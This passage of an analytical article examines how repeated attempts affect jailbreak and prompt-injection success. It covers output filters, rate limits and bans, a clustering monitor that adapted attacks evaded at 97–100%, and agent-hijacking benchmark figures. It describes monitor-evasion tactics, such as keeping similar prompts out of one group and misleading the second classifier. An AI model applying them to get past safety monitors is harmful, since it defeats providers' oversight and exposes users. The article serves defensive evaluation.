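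The output filter blocks any response that contains text from the chatbot's instructions, and three runs of 5,000 attempts recorded no leaks. But the scoring program also looks for exact matches, so a paraphrased or encoded secret could pass the filter and not be counted as a leak. The result therefore shows only that the filter reliably blocks exact copies. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend keeping secrets out of the instructions wherever possible, which removes the problem.

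They conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. But when they removed the output filter from the full combination, only 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked anything, and the highest score was 0.1. Revealing a single secret would have scored 0.3, so the remaining defences together protected all three secrets for 500 rounds.

This kind of filter suits secrets that a developer can list in advance. It is harder to apply to harmful requests in general, because dangerous instructions can be worded in any way, so the output filter has to be a classifier, which can make errors. The study also didn't measure how often the defences blocked harmless use.

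### Rate limits and account bans

A repeated attack also sends more prompts than ordinary use does, and the prompts are more alike. With a limit of 100 prompts a day per account, 10,000 attempts take 100 days from one account but only one day from 100 accounts. How well a rate limit works therefore depends on how well the provider controls who can open an account.

Suspending accounts can be more effective because failed attempts count towards a suspension. Suppose a provider suspends any account with ten flagged prompts among its last 100, and a classifier flags 95% of an attacker's attempts. The attacker gets about 11 attempts per account, and so has roughly a 1% chance per account of succeeding on a request with $p = 0.001$. Making 1,000 attempts would take about 95 accounts.

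An ordinary user whose prompts are flagged 0.35% of the time would almost never reach ten flags in 100 prompts if the errors were independent. But the errors are often related, since a nurse or a security researcher may send many prompts on the same sensitive subject. The provider could respond to a run of flags with a human review or a stricter filter before suspending the account. Luo and Han note that providers may already apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations.

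*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its automated search triggers so many flags that many providers would ban the attacker. None of these studies measured how well rate limits or bans work in practice.

### Detection across many queries

A monitor can also look at several prompts together. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one that adds up signs of harm over a conversation. Among 6,000 conversations, it caught 12.1% of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 15.1% of the others. It performed poorly because the attacks split a harmful task into steps that each looked harmless. Best-of-N repeats the whole request every time, so it should be easier to detect.

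Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a monitor designed for repeated attacks. It compares prompts from all users, so opening more accounts doesn't hide an attack. The monitor works in four steps:

1. A classifier judges each new prompt by itself.
2. Using an embedding model, the program adds the prompt to the group of earlier prompts with the most similar meaning, or starts a new group.
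3. When a group reaches five different prompts, a second classifier reads them together and decides whether they look like an attack.
4. If they do, the monitor blocks every later prompt that falls into that group.

The researchers attacked 35 HarmBench requests, most chosen because they were hard to break. With only the first classifier in place, an evolutionary search got 77% of them past the filter, and a version of PAIR got 80%. The monitor cut these rates to 0% and 9%, and also stopped Best-of-N. An attack counted as successful if the request got past the filter, whether or not a model would then have answered it.

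Sabolić and colleagues then adapted both attacks to evade the monitor. One adaptation kept similar prompts from collecting in the same group, and another misled the second classifier. Success rates rose to between 97% and 100%. The monitor is therefore strong against existing attack programs but weak against an attacker who knows how it works and can send many queries. The adapted attacks were allowed 9,600 queries per request for PAIR and 250,000 for the evolutionary search.

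It also blocked 3.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.35% for the first classifier alone. An attacker can increase these false refusals by getting the monitor to block groups that contain ordinary users' questions. In one test, 250 hostile prompts, about 0.1% of all traffic, raised the false-refusal rate by a further 5.2 percentage points.

Sabolić and colleagues used general-purpose models as classifiers and public chat records as the harmless traffic, so a provider's rates could differ. Better instructions for the second classifier might reduce the false refusals, but the researchers left that for later work. They also didn't measure the delay, storage and extra model calls the monitor would add.

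## Repeated attempts in published safety tests

Developers and government institutes also run repeated attacks on commercial models. The clearest figures broken down by number of attempts are for prompt injection against agents, which are models that use tools on a person's behalf. These tests use scenarios instead of requests. Each scenario combines a task for the agent, such as summarising an inbox, with a harmful action the attacker wants, such as forwarding private messages.

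### Government tests of agent hijacking

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published early results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* on 17 January 2025. It uses "agent hijacking" for prompt injections that turn an agent against its user. Repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary by the software company Weights & Biases.

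The rise is smaller than it would be if every attack had the same chance of success on each independent attempt. At 57% per attempt, a second attempt alone would have brought the rate to 82%. Some attacks must therefore have been much more likely to succeed than others, as with the requests in a Best-of-N test.

Those tests covered models from 2024 or earlier. CAISI later joined the UK AI Security Institute, several developers and the security company Gray Swan in analysing a public competition. CAISI reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. The published ranking orders the models by the share of attempts that succeeded. That share depends partly on how people play, because someone who fails 50 times before finding a working attack lowers it even though they have broken the scenario.

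### One benchmark at 1, 10 and 15 attempts

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which developers can run on models that the competitors never saw. Anthropic gives results in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report it published with those models in September 2026. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. The attacks are fixed, so a second attempt either uses another stored attack or repeats one, without adapting to the first result. The table shows the chance of at least one success.

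| Target model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gray Swan ran these tests without Anthropic's defences against prompt injection, but with the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. When one of those classifiers flags a request, the product can pass it to an older model, which answers instead. This happened in 23% of the runs on Fable 5.1.

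The Fable 5.1 row is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. Success also varied widely by kind of task. After 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a graphical desktop, 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use. The same model would have scored worse on a benchmark with more desktop scenarios.

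For Fable 5, the separate success rates for runs with and without the older model average about 1.25%, roughly twice the 0.6% in the table. The table's figure probably weights scenarios or attacks differently.

Changes to the benchmark can also be mistaken for changes in a model. In August, TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported success rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8, on a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. In September, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8% on the larger set, with the blocking classifiers switched on. Comparing the September figure for Opus 5 with the August figure for Opus 4.8 would suggest almost no improvement, though on the August version the newer model's rate was less than half the older one's.

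TechFeed also reports that this benchmark replaced an earlier one on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. On an earlier Gray Swan test, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. Hard cases slowed the attack here too, but the 63% would still have been difficult to predict from the single-attempt rate.

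### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

To test coding agents, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built from search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Dividing that number by the total number of scenarios gives ASR@200.

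The table gives both, for the attacker used in earlier system cards and for a stronger one that Gray Swan trained for longer on more varied attacks. All the models used extended reasoning. The probes, an extra defence, inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

| Attacker | Target model | Attempts | Scenarios (of 40) | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
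|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 2.05% | 18 |
| Earlier | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 0.39% | 11 |
| Earlier | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 0.09% | 5 |
| Stronger | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 | 12.80% | 36 |
| Stronger | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 | 18.21% | 40 |
| Stronger | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 | 15.76% | 35 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 by four-fifths. But with 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario, with or without the probes.

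The count that matters depends on the attacker. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If an agent obeys it 2% of the time, about 20 users are harmed, and a defence that halves the rate halves the harm. An attacker who wants one particular company's data and can keep trying cares about the scenario count.

The table also shows how much results depend on the attacker. With the same scenarios and number of attempts, the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% when the attacker changed. In February, the same kind of test produced no successes in 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reported. Given the later results, that zero is evidence only that one attacker failed.

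Anthropic says the test deliberately favors Shade, because real attackers usually can't train on the deployment they want to attack, and making many attempts raises their risk of detection. This is a fair reason not to treat the 90% figure as a forecast of real attacks, but a weaker reason to rely on the lower figures, since Gray Swan also trained the earlier attacker on the same 40 scenarios.

The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect another model's responses. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses because the cybersecurity classifier kept flagging the coding tasks. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. These results are encouraging, but users of the product face the combined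 rate for all the models that answer requests. The classifier also determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and it may have sent the more dangerous ones elsewhere.

### Small numbers of scenarios

Shade's desktop test has only 14 scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. Without probes, Anthropic recorded two successes in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, and five on Opus 5 with extended reasoning, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore resisted more attempts but fewer scenarios than Opus 5, though both differences are too small to mean much.

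The desktop results in February had been far worse. On Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. Those last two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, so this test probably also had 14 scenarios, with the safeguards protecting three of them. The fall from 11 broken scenarios to one or two in seven months is too large to be due to chance, though the attacker may have changed as well as the models.

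The browser test has more scenarios and a weaker attacker. Anthropic tried attacks developed against Opus 4.7 ten times in each of 110 environments, where a program checked whether the agent had carried out the planted instruction. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, in ten environments. With auto mode, which adds the probes and a classifier that can block the agent's actions, none succeeded. Zero successes in 110 environments is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 3% of similar environments. The test also doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed by developing attacks against auto mode itself.

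### What a single-attempt rate leaves open

Many published figures give only the share of attempts that succeeded. VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.8 system card of May 2026, for example, gives 7.03% for Shade's attempts in coding and 2.09% with safeguards. Let $r$ be such a rate, averaged over equally weighted scenarios. If attempts are independent and the attacker doesn't learn from them, the success rate after $N$ attempts must lie within

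$$r \;\le\; \text{ASR@}N \;\le\; 1-(1-r)^N.$$

The lower limit applies when attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest, and the upper limit applies when all scenarios are equally vulnerable. For $r = 2.09\%$ and $N = 200$, the limits are 2% and 99%.

The results for the earlier Shade attacker on Opus 5 show how wide this range is. A reader could conclude from the 2.68% alone only that the scenario rate was between 2.7% and 99.6%. The measured rate was 67.5%.

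An average success rate over many attempts doesn't show how often at least one of them succeeds. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment and reported successes as a share of all attacks. It calls this attacker "Best-of-N", but a Best-of-N rate would count an environment as a success for the attacker if any of the 100 attempts worked. For Opus 4.5, the reported rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

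A rate of 1.4% over 100 attempts is an average of 1.4 successes per environment. The attacker could have succeeded once or twice in every environment, or on all 100 attempts in a very few. The formula's upper limit of 76% doesn't hold because this attacker adapts. The figures are good evidence that the new safeguards block far more attacks than the old ones, but they don't indicate how many environments a persistent attacker could break.

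### Why two developers' rates may not be comparable

The tests differ in almost everything that affects the result:

| Test | Attempts | Does the attacker adapt to the tested model? | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Over 250,000 in total | Yes, people write the attacks | Attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1, 10 and 15 | No, the attacks are fixed | At least one success |
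| Shade, coding | 200 per scenario | Trained on earlier models, then run unchanged | Both |
| Browser, Fable 5.1 | 10 per scenario | No, the attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7 | Both |
| Browser, Opus 4.5 | 100 per environment | Yes | Attempts |

Developers also differ in how finely they break down their results. VentureBeat wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, unlike other developers' cards, gave separate prompt-injection results for each kind of environment. An overall rate from another company could hide a gap like the one between desktop use and coding.

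Even results from one benchmark may not be directly comparable. After 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from any other developer. Most of the other models were between 24% and 53%. Every model faced the same attacks, supplied by Gray Swan, and Anthropic left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look weaker. But Gray Swan tested Claude with its prompt-injection defences off and its blocking classifiers on. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which Anthropic acknowledges may include extra safeguards.

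The two rates therefore come from products in different configurations. This mismatch probably doesn't explain Claude's lead, because the older model that took over some of Fable 5.1's requests was about as resistant as Fable 5.1, and any hidden safeguards on Gemini would have narrowed the gap. The ninefold difference would be very hard to interpret if the two figures had come from separate documents, with different attacks and an unknown number of attempts.

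Gray Swan found that the Claude 5 models had used reasoning in runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards, because a default setting had changed. The setting matters because, in the stronger coding test, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 19% of attempts with reasoning and 40% without it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the detailed figures for Fable 5.1 describe a superseded model.
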